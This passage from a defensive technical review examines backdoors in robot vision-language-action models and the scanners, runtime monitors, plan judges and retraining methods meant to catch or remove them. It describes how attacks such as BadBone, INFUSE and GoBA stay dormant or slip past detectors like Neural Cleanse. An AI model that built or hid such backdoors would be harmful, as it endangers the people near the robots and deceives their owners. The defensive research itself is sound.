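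These filters are even less suited to robot data. They usually compare examples within a class, such as all the images labelled "stop sign", and a demonstration has no such label. The strongest variation in a robot dataset may also come from something innocent, such as a different camera or a dark room. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes a filter for language models, argues more generally that existing filters depend on having enough data to compare, especially when poisoned examples are heavily outnumbered, as they are with three poisoned episodes in 320.

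The survey also describes a defence that works during training. Models often learn a backdoor faster than the real task, so the developer sets aside the examples that the model fits unusually early and later trains it to unlearn them. This might catch a fixed pose paired with one odd word. An attack that imitates normal demonstrations would be harder to catch. Xu and colleagues found that training error fell along almost the same curve in their backdoored models as in clean ones.

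### How Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger

A firm that downloads a base model usually can't inspect all its training data, so it has to examine the model itself. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner for image classifiers, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class the model can output, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model choose that class whatever image the patch is on. In symbols, for class y it looks for a mask m (which pixels to cover) and a pattern p (what to cover them with) that minimise

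average of L( f((1 − m)·x + m·p), y ) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the model, L measures how far its answer is from y, |m| is the size of the mask and λ sets how strongly the search favours small ones.

It usually takes a large patch to make a clean model classify every image as, say, a "truck". A backdoor creates a shortcut to one class, so a much smaller patch works for that class than for the others. Neural Cleanse measures how far the smallest patch is from the median size, in units of the typical spread, and flags the model if the result is above 2. If most classes need about 100 pixels, with a spread of 15, and one needs only 12, the score is (100 − 12)/15, or about 5.9.

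A VLA has no short list of classes to try. Each OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible single actions. Continuous policies such as π0 have no discrete list of actions.

The search also assumes that the trigger always produces the same output. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a detector for use while a robot is operating, points out that a robot backdoor need not do this, because the action needed to reach the attacker's goal changes as the arm moves. To put a toxic box on the right of the table, the arm might have to go left, then down, then right. No single action would appear in every frame, so the search would have no fixed output to look for.

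Even a successful search would be hard to interpret. Objects are supposed to change what a robot does, so the arm may be right to move toward a patch that looks like a cup. Clean VLAs are also vulnerable to adversarial patterns, so a search for a small patch that ruins the task would probably find one in them too. A search over pixels also can't find a trigger that is a word or a starting pose.

Some backdoors are closer to the kind Neural Cleanse was designed to find. A backdoor that opens the gripper changes the same single number every time, so a developer could search for a patch that opens the gripper in every image. A backdoor that sends the arm to one fixed pose is similar. These would be sensible first targets for a VLA scanner, though the search would be harder if the trigger worked only in one part of the image, as DropVLA's did.

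*PolicyCleanse* (2022), an earlier method, scanned policies rather than classifiers. It looked for backdoors in agents trained by reinforcement learning, where the trigger was a sequence of actions by another player. The method searched for sequences that made the agent's later rewards collapse, which didn't require knowing what the agent would do wrong. It found triggers in backdoored agents, though less often for some types than others, and none in clean ones. Applying this to a VLA would require a simulator for the firm's task and a far larger search, because the trigger could be almost any object, phrase or pose.

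### BadBone and the limits of scanning

Scanners can also fail on the image classifiers they were made for. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that users adapt by prompt learning. Here, the user leaves the downloaded model unchanged and trains only a border of pixels that goes around each image and steers the model towards a new task. The attacker simulates this step in advance and trains the model to misbehave only when both a learned border and the trigger are present.

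The backdoor was dormant before adaptation. When the researchers added the trigger to ordinary images, a backdoored ResNet18 model chose the attacker's class 0.10% of the time, the same rate as a clean model and as random guessing among 1,000 classes. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the trigger worked 98.7% of the time on a larger backdoored model, ResNet50, compared with 12.4% on a clean one.

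Yang and colleagues then ran three detectors on six backdoored models, some targeted (the trigger leads to one chosen class) and some untargeted (it leads to various wrong classes). The detectors were Neural Cleanse; ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and checks for suspicious effects; and MNTD, which was trained on 200 clean and 200 backdoored models to tell the two apart.

| Backdoored model | Neural Cleanse score (flags above 2) | ABS verdict | Share of MNTD's 50 classifiers that flagged it |
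|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, targeted | 1.13 | Clean | 2% |
| ResNet50, targeted | 1.37 | Clean | 2% |
| BiT-M-RN50, targeted | 1.03 | Clean | 98% |
| ResNet18, untargeted | 1.28 | Clean | 6% |
| ResNet50, untargeted | 1.37 | Clean | 40% |
| BiT-M-RN50, untargeted | 1.45 | Clean | 100% |

MNTD's success with the BiT models is hard to judge because the paper gives no results for clean versions. A detector that flagged every BiT model, clean or not, would produce the same two figures.

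The backdoor's dormancy before customisation doesn't explain why the models passed these detectors, because Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on the adapted models, with the border in place, when the trigger alone was enough to set off the backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* nevertheless attributes the results to dormancy, reasoning that the user scans the model before customising it, and the paper offers a similar explanation. Neural Cleanse could have missed the three untargeted models because they have no single target class, but that doesn't explain why it missed the targeted ones.

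This is worse for a robot developer than the dormancy explanation, since scanning again after adaptation wouldn't have solved the problem. Scanning both before and after adaptation is still worthwhile, because a dormant backdoor gives a scanner even less to find. It is uncertain how far the result applies to VLAs, because robot developers usually fine-tune a model instead of training a border of pixels, and *BadBone* depends on the attacker roughly anticipating the user's task. Help Net Security reports no record of the attack in deployed systems.

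### Resetting suspicious weights

If a firm can't find the trigger, it might look for weights that seem suspicious and reset them. Zhou and colleagues tried this in an audit that reset a selected fraction of a VLA's modules to counter INFUSE, which hides its backdoor in the parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes.

Resetting 5% of the modules lowered the average attack success rate from 95.3% to 94.6%. Resetting 20% lowered it to 90.4%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.0% to 93.2%, which accounts for some of the drop in attack success rate. The robot's success rate with the trigger present, calculated from the formula for attack success rate, rose only from about 3% to about 6%.

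The paper gives little detail on how the audit chose its modules. The audit's name, ΔW auditing, suggests that it ranked them by how much their weights had changed. If the audit compared the model before and after the user's training, it would have selected the modules that change most, which are not where INFUSE puts its backdoor. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future audits look for unusually static modules instead. But their own measurements show that the vision and language parts of a clean model are static too, so this check would make most of a clean VLA look suspicious.

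Comparing the weights with a trusted copy, where one exists, would be more informative. SmolVLA's developers froze its vision-language part, so those weights should match the published SmolVLM-2 weights, apart from any change in number format. Any other difference would show that somebody had altered them. This check wouldn't work for a base model whose publisher retrained every part, since all the weights would differ for legitimate reasons. It would also miss a backdoor already in the original.

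### Why a good test score says little about a backdoor

Before deployment, the packing firm will run its robot on cups and boxes, and perhaps on LIBERO. How much a pass should reassure it depends on how often a backdoored model would also pass:

odds of a backdoor after a pass = odds before × P(pass | backdoor) / P(pass | clean)

If a backdoored model performs as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent, both are equally likely to pass a test that doesn't include the trigger, so a pass doesn't change the odds that the model is backdoored. The test is still useful for confirming that the robot can pack cups.

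In experiments, backdoored models have scored nearly as well as clean ones. Kalra and colleagues' poisoned driving policy averaged 839, against 841 for a clean one. Across four VLAs, Huang and colleagues' backdoored models averaged 3 to 4 percentage points below the published scores of clean models, and the gap was only 0.2 points for π0 on one LIBERO suite. The published scores may come from slightly different test procedures, so a buyer couldn't conclude much from such small differences. Benchmarks can catch clumsier attacks. The ResNet50 model in *BadBone* lost about four points on its original task, and someone comparing its score with the published figure might have questioned the drop.

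A test can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. If the attacker chose one of 5,000 household objects as the trigger and the firm tests 50 of them, it has a 1% chance of including the right one. The object may also have to be the right size or in the right place. If the trigger combines one of those objects with a specific word from a list of 1,000, there are five million possible combinations.

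Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built backdoors of this kind in SmolVLA. With one set of recordings, a backdoor that required two cues responded to the full trigger in 79% of tests and never to a partial one. With another set, a partial trigger worked about as often (46%) as the full one (43%). These tests measured the model's predictions on recorded images, not the behavior of a moving robot.

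Syeda and Elmahallawy also checked whether the model's outputs looked abnormal when the trigger was present. An outlier detector flagged 96% to 98% of the triggered outputs from State Backdoor, the starting-pose attack, but only 1% to 18% of those from two of their own designs. A test that compared the overall distribution of actions did flag their designs on the same recordings. Neither result helps much before deployment, because the researchers supplied the trigger, which a developer wouldn't know.

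### What signatures and inventories prove

The firm can also check where its files came from. To sign a model, the publisher computes a checksum of the file and uses a private key to create a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is identical to the one signed with the private key. However, a thief who steals the private key could sign files too, and the firm has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher and not to someone with a similar name.

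A valid signature also does not show that the publisher's training was clean, because an honest publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned recordings would still sign the result.

An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software further by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the two files. But most firms can't afford to retrain a large VLA, and even with identical data, small differences in how processors do arithmetic usually produce different weights. A publisher can list and sign the datasets it used, but the firm generally has to trust that the list is complete.

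Dataset histories have similar limits. Hugging Face keeps a record of changes to each dataset, so a developer can see which account changed a file and when, and can pin one version to keep out later edits. This would help if an intruder altered an honest contributor's recordings, but not if the first upload was already poisoned, because the history would then contain no record of tampering.

A component inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists what a product contains. For a robot running SmolVLA, a useful one would name SmolVLM-2, SigLIP, SmolLM2, the community datasets, the firm's own recordings and the version of LeRobot, with a checksum for each. The list wouldn't reveal a backdoor in any of them, but if someone later reports that an encoder or dataset is compromised, the firm can use it to find which of its robots are affected. Fine-tuning creates a new file that the original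 signature doesn't cover, so the firm should sign its own version and record what went into it.

### What EU law requires

Three EU regulations are relevant to this problem, but none requires a specific backdoor test. The dates below are when their main duties start to apply.

| Regulation | Main duties apply from | What it could cover in a robot | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 2 August 2027 as adopted; August 2028 under a provisional deal of May 2026 | Training data and pretrained parts of a high-risk system | Many robot policies may not count as high-risk |
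| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Software and data on which the machine's safety depends | Says nothing specific about poisoned training data |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027; reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | The connected robot, its software and third-party components | Unclear how far it reaches weights and datasets |

The AI Act comes closest to naming the threat. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data (data poisoning) or the pretrained components used in training (model poisoning). Article 10 requires developers of these systems to manage the quality of their training data and track its origin.

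Whether this applies to the packing robot depends on what its model does. AI in a machine generally counts as high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the law requires an outside body to assess it. A model that spots people and stops the arm could qualify. One that only chooses how to grip a cup, while a separate system limits the arm's force and speed, probably wouldn't. The provisional deal of May 2026 would move most requirements for AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into rules under the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers need to check the final text.

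The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical to safety and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also keep evidence of interventions in that software. These duties are better suited to cases where an intruder replaces a robot's policy than to cases where the publisher trained a backdoor into it before the manufacturer downloaded it. However, the regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by others to create a hazard, which could arguably include a known kind of backdoor.

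Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must take due care when using third-party components, including open-source ones, and must keep an inventory of at least the main software components. The act defines software as computer code. A library such as LeRobot clearly fits that definition, but a file of weights may not, and a training dataset that never ships with the robot is even harder to include. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. If someone recognised a backdoor being used against a robot on the EU market, the manufacturer might therefore have to report it.

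All three regulations put most of the burden on the company that sells the finished robot. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts people who share open-source software outside any business. The AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to help the manufacturer comply, but exempts most who publish under a free and open-source licence. A hobbyist who uploads 50 recordings therefore has few duties under these rules, and the firm that trains on the recordings must check them.

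## Can a backdoor be detected while the robot runs, and then removed?

Monitors that read a VLA's internal activity have caught most triggered rollouts in simulation, and one retraining method has almost completely removed three different backdoors. Neither is ready to protect a working robot, because nearly every alarm will be false if triggers are rare, and the retraining works only after somebody has found the trigger.

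A backdoor acts only while its trigger is present. A monitor is already running when the trigger appears, so unlike any check before deployment, it doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger in advance.

### Why degrading the camera image doesn't work

The simplest defence is to degrade every camera image slightly before the policy receives it, in the hope that this destroys the trigger. Researchers have tried adding random noise and using JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.

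*BadVLA* reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 98.8% with unaltered images, 97.7% with heavy compression and 94.1% with the strongest noise. Even this small drop may only reflect the model getting worse at its tasks in general, which also lowers ASR. With the strongest noise, the backdoored model completed 86.7% of LIBERO-Object tasks without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for an unattacked model.

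Zhou and colleagues report that compression lowered the ASR of INFUSE, the backdoor built to outlast fine-tuning, from 95.3% to 87.5%, while noise lowered it to 91.5%. Under the ASR formula, these figures imply that the robot's success rate with the trigger present rose from about 3% to 7% with compression and barely changed with noise. Fu and colleagues then repeated the test on both attacks, with 500 triggered rollouts for each filter on each LIBERO suite, and the robot never completed a task.

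A mug used as a trigger is still recognisable in a grainy image. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their trigger depends on robust features of the object rather than fine detail, and *BadVLA* explains its triggers similarly. The policy must also recognise the cup it is meant to pick up in the same degraded image, so a filter strong enough to hide the mug would probably hide the cup too. These filters may work better against adversarial patterns that depend on exact pixel values.

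### How TrustVLA finds a trigger and covers it

Fu and colleagues' own defence, TrustVLA (July 2026), changes only the suspicious part of an image. It first measures how uncertain the model is about each patch of the scene. At every layer, it converts a patch's internal numbers into an amount of support for each of the V tokens in the language model's vocabulary. If E is the total support, the uncertainty is

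u = V / (E + 2V)

In an ordinary scene, u varies from patch to patch. In models attacked with BadVLA or INFUSE, it becomes nearly uniform when the trigger appears. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the trigger raising the support for many patches together. Suppose two patches have E = V and E = 4V, so their uncertainties are 1/3 and 1/6. If the trigger multiplies both values of E by 100, the uncertainties fall to about 0.010 and 0.002, and the difference between them almost disappears.

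TrustVLA combines three signs into a single score: this flattening, abnormal levels of support, and unusual variation at the first layer. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set from clean rollouts, so the owner doesn't need an example of the trigger.

After an alarm, TrustVLA searches for the part of the image that caused it. It starts with patches that receive more of the model's attention in the late layers than across all layers. An ordinary cup can attract attention too, so TrustVLA covers each candidate region in turn and recalculates the score. It accepts a region only if covering it brings the score back to normal and the region occupies at most 16 of the image's 256 patches. It then paints over the region to match its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the policy. If no region qualifies, the robot is supposed to stop.

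When Fu and colleagues skipped the covering test and chose regions by attention alone, robots attacked with BadVLA completed 74% of triggered tasks, compared with 88% with the full search. But the test checks only the score, and a normal score doesn't guarantee a correct movement.

| Attack and robot | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | 94.0–98.6% | 0% | 84.0–97.6% |
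| INFUSE, OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | 92.6–98.0% | 0% | 86.6–97.4% |
| BadVLA, π0.5, four LIBERO suites | 79.8–96.0% | 0–0.6% | 60.6–90.8% |
| BadVLA, π0.5, real arm, berries | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| BadVLA, π0.5, real arm, blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

On OpenVLA, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 rollouts with BadVLA's trigger and all 2,000 with INFUSE's. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for each attack, and the task success rate on clean rollouts fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. Monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each clean query. The policy itself took a little over 100 milliseconds.

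On the real arm, TrustVLA recovered most of the performance lost to the trigger. The attack itself had also made the robot worse at the berry task, and TrustVLA couldn't reverse that.

TrustVLA can repair an image only if the trigger occupies a small patch that the robot doesn't need to see. If the trigger is a word or a starting pose, there is nothing in the image to paint over. A change in the room's lighting affects too many patches. If the trigger is an upside-down cup that the robot must pick up, painting over it would make the task impossible. Fu and colleagues intend the robot to stop in such cases, but it will stop only if the score rises, and their main tests used only visible patches and objects.

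When tested against a version of BadVLA trained to evade it, TrustVLA detected the attack in all 50 triggered rollouts at each of two settings. This was a small test on one suite, and a determined attacker could try other methods.

### Catching a robot that moves competently

A robot attacked with BadVLA strays off course, whereas one attacked with GoBA smoothly picks up the wrong object. TrustVLA is poor at detecting the second kind of failure. *TMT* (October 2026) tested it on GoBA, where it flagged 18% of the triggered rollouts and 51% of the harmless ones. *TMT* used its own reimplementation of TrustVLA, which might have been worse than the original, but it caught every BadVLA rollout with few false alarms.

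The paper's own detector, also called TMT, trains two small networks on rollouts of the suspect robot in which no trigger was present, whether or not the robot completed its task. The networks produce two scores, called here the input score and the layer score.

The input score measures how far the tokens entering the model are from those in harmless rollouts. In training, the network receives a blend of a harmless input X and random noise ε, and it learns to predict the direction ε − X, much as a flow-matching policy learns movements. In use, TMT adds no noise. The best prediction is then −X, because the noise averages zero, and the score is

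input score = average of (X + f(X))²

where f(X) is the network's prediction and the average covers all the numbers in X. For a familiar input, X and f(X) nearly cancel. For an unfamiliar one, the prediction is worse and the score rises. The network also receives a summary of the robot's previous input, which helps it allow for normal changes during a task.

The layer score measures whether the model processes its input in the usual way. If H_ℓ is the set of numbers at layer ℓ, the other network learns to predict

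H_(ℓ+1) − H_ℓ

from H_ℓ alone, after scaling for the usual size of the change. A large error means that the layer has transformed its input unusually, even if the input looked ordinary. TMT averages the largest errors at one chosen pair of layers, and it raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

The researchers trained the detectors on three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and tested them on tasks from the remaining seven, using backdoored copies of OpenVLA-OFT. The table gives trigger detection rates (the share of triggered rollouts that raised an alarm) and false-rejection rates (the share of harmless rollouts that raised one).

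| Attack | TMT: detected | TMT: false rejections | TMT: average delay | TrustVLA: detected | TrustVLA: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 queries | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 queries | 18% | 50.86% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 queries | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A query is one run of the policy, so the delay in seconds depends on how many actions the robot carries out between queries. At SmolVLA's 50 actions per query and 30 actions a second, the average delay of 5.68 queries would last more than nine seconds. DropVLA opens the gripper in a fraction of a second, so the alarm would usually come after the robot had dropped what it was holding. The average also leaves out the rollouts that TMT missed.

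TMT needs an earlier incident to reach these detection rates, because it selects the pair of layers to monitor only after the input score has flagged a suspicious rollout on a familiar task and the layer errors have confirmed it. TMT would probably detect a first incident on a familiar task, where the input score alone caught 95.4% of GoBA rollouts and 100% of DropVLA rollouts. On unfamiliar tasks, the input score alone caught only 0.57% and 15.2%, so a robot that first encountered GoBA's trigger during a new task would have almost no protection.

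*TMT* repeatedly describes its comparison as post hoc, which normally means that the researchers settled part of the analysis after seeing results. This tends to favour the method they were developing. The results also depend heavily on the choice of threshold. STRIP, an older detector that disturbs the input several times and compares the outputs, caught only 4% of GoBA rollouts. Yet it scored a randomly chosen triggered rollout above a randomly chosen harmless one 94% of the time, compared with 98.3% for TMT. STRIP would have looked much stronger with a better threshold, but it runs the policy several times for each image, which made it too slow for the researchers' real arm.

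On a real WidowX arm running π0.5, TMT was trained on two tasks and tested on two others. It detected every GoBA rollout and rejected no harmless ones. RND, a simple method that uses only the robot's physical state, did equally well. RND had caught almost nothing in the simulated GoBA test, so the real-world attack was probably easy to detect. In the demonstration, the robot was told to put a carrot in a pot but instead moved a knife to the middle of the table, which may have made the arm's movements unusual enough to reveal the attack. The test covered 30 rollouts per task, too few to rule out a false-rejection rate of several percent.

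Attackers can also adapt. In November 2026, Syeda and Elmahallawy reported that some detectors miss backdoors that can be suppressed, while others still flag them.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 rollout in 10,000 contains the trigger (an invented figure). In a million rollouts, 100 are triggered, and at its GoBA rates TMT would catch about 83. It would also reject 8.57% of the other 999,900, or about 85,700. The share of alarms that are real is

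83 / (83 + 85,700) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. A robot that performed 500 rollouts a day would raise about 43 false alarms every day and a true one about every 24 days.

The owner can improve these odds by recording harmless rollouts of every task the robot will do and training TMT on them. With all ten tasks in its training data, TMT detected 95.4% of GoBA rollouts and rejected 0.6% of harmless ones. About one alarm in 64 would then be real, and TMT would raise about three false alarms a day on the robot that runs 500 rollouts a day.

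Even if a detector raises no false alarms in a test, the test may be too small to show that its false-alarm rate is low enough. If it rejects none of n harmless rollouts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. TMT's DropVLA percentages are consistent with about 250 harmless rollouts, so its true false-rejection rate could be as high as 1.2%. TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 rollouts, so its rate could be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, about one alarm in 16 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and confirming that would take about 30,000 harmless rollouts with no false alarms.

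This calculation treats rollouts as independent, but a trigger often appears in several rollouts in a row. A mug left on the table could set off the backdoor in every rollout until somebody moved it, so a burst of alarms deserves more attention than a single one. False alarms also cluster, such as when the robot starts a new task or the lighting changes. The owner could remove objects one at a time to see when the alarms stop. If the robot also starts working properly again when they stop, a backdoor is a much more likely explanation.

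### What should the robot do when an alarm sounds?

Stopping is usually a sensible default for an arm working at a table, but it can also be dangerous. An arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame leaves the pan there, and one that cuts power to its motors may sag or drop its load. A walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall over. If GoBA has already made the arm pick up a knife, stopping leaves the knife in the air, possibly close to someone.

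A developer could instead plan a safe response for each stage of a task. The arm might slow down, keep its gripper closed, move to a safe position and call a person. A separate, conventional controller should carry this out, because the policy that caused the alarm can't be trusted. The experiments on TMT measured alarms and those on TrustVLA measured task completion, but neither tested whether a stop or a retreat was physically safe.

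The robot's response to an alarm also has to suit the number of false alarms. People who must restart a robot 43 times a day will soon switch the detector off. The first alarm could make the robot slow down and save its recordings, and a second could make it stop. This wouldn't help against a sudden gripper release, which leaves no time for a second alarm. In that case, a fixed rule that keeps the gripper closed while the arm is carrying something might help more than a faster detector.

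Automatic stopping also lets an attacker disrupt a robot that has no backdoor. Someone who knows what sets off the detector could halt a production line with an odd-looking object.

TrustVLA's repair lets the robot keep working, but a false alarm could lead it to paint over a person's hand, and the policy would then move as if the hand weren't there. Any separate system that detects people should therefore receive the original image. Fu and colleagues tested plain white and grey patches and saw no false alarms in 20 rollouts with each. However, they tested only one task, and a plain patch is a much simpler test than a hand.

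### Checking a plan before the arm moves

If a robot has a separate planner, software can reject a harmful step before the arm starts on it. *MuTRAP* (2025) describes a backdoor in such a planner. The same research group later built a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a trusted language model to judge each step in the plan.

PROTEA first reduces the description of the scene to the objects involved in the plan. The judge then receives one step at a time, along with the earlier steps and the current state of the scene, and labels the step malicious or not. If the step passes, another call to the language model updates the scene. After "pour detergent into the glass", for example, the scene records that the glass contains detergent. If the judge rejects a step, the robot stops and the system makes a new plan.

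Tracking the scene is meant to reveal harm that is spread over several steps. Pouring detergent into a glass might be part of cleaning, and emptying a glass into a coffee maker is normal. The danger is clear only when the judge's record of the scene includes what is in the glass.

To test this, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 everyday plans from the VirtualHome simulator and inserted steps from 91 harmful behaviours, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave and switching it on. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps came between the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with showing the judge the whole plan at once. In the table, recall is the share of harmful plans the judge caught, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

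| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these three models, checking step by step caught no more harmful plans and produced many more false alarms. Judges flagged a robot for walking towards a bin before it had thrown anything away, and for wasteful actions such as discarding clean towels. But PROTEA helped three weaker judges catch more harmful plans, including among the hardest ones. When shown the whole plan instead, Llama-3.3-70B caught 78.7% of harmful plans, while Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-4 caught only about half.

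This evidence suggests that a developer with a strong judge would do better to show it the whole plan. All six judges are older models, though, and a current one may need less help. Both methods would also have lower precision in a home, where harmful plans are far rarer than they were in the test. The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves instead of taking plans from a backdoored planner.

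PROTEA can't protect an end-to-end VLA, which produces movements without a written plan. It also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and that the robot follows the plan, so a compromised vision model could still send the arm to the wrong object.

### Removing a backdoor once someone has found the trigger

An owner who confirms that a model has a backdoor can replace the model with a clean one, if one exists. Repairing the compromised model is harder. Fu and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes suspicious parts of a network, on a model attacked with INFUSE. On LIBERO-Spatial, the robot failed all 500 clean rollouts after the repair, so the repair destroyed the robot's skill along with any backdoor.

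Another repair tested on the INFUSE model was to reset the 20% of modules that differed most from a clean base model. With the trigger present, the robot's success rate rose from zero to 77.2% on LIBERO-Spatial and 61.4% on LIBERO-Object, but only to 1.0% on LIBERO-Goal and 15.0% on LIBERO-10. The repair did almost nothing against BadVLA. It also requires a clean copy of the base model, and an owner who had one could fine-tune that instead.

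*TMT* describes a more successful method, self-distillation, which doesn't need a clean model. A backdoored robot still behaves correctly when the trigger is absent, so it can serve as its own teacher.

The researchers make two copies of the backdoored policy, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that they retrain. They set up two versions of the same scene, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher receives only the scene without the trigger and chooses its movements, and the robot carries out those same movements in both scenes. This produces pairs of observations, o without the trigger and õ with it, that otherwise match. The student then learns to give the teacher's correct action for both by minimising the average of

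‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(õ) − teacher(o)‖²

The first term preserves the robot's ordinary skill, and the second teaches it to ignore the trigger. Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations lacks the second term.

| Attack | Before: no trigger | Before: trigger | After: no trigger | After: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
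| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

On the original LIBERO-10 tasks, the retrained robots succeeded 92.2% to 95.5% of the time with the trigger present, about as often as without it. The evaluation covers only simulation, and *TMT* calls it preliminary.

The owner has to know the trigger to build the paired scenes, and a TMT alarm doesn't identify it. TrustVLA marks the suspicious region of the image, so it could identify a trigger that is a visible patch or object, like those in BadVLA and INFUSE. It would be little help with GoBA, which it rarely detects. Watching what the robot picks up could also mislead the owner. In the real-arm test, the robot moved a knife, but the trigger was an aubergine. The owner would have to reproduce the failure and remove objects one by one, and perhaps also vary the instruction and starting pose.

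The pairs are easy to make in a simulator, where software can add or remove an object and replay the same movements exactly. On a real arm, small differences would build up between the two runs. The owner could instead digitally add the trigger to recorded images, but the student might learn to ignore the edited version and still react to the real object.

The model may also have other triggers left after one is removed. *MuTRAP* put several trigger words into a single planner, and a VLA could in principle hold several as well. The owner would therefore need to keep the monitor running after the repair. They would also need to recalibrate it on new harmless rollouts, because retraining changes the internal activity that the monitor measures.
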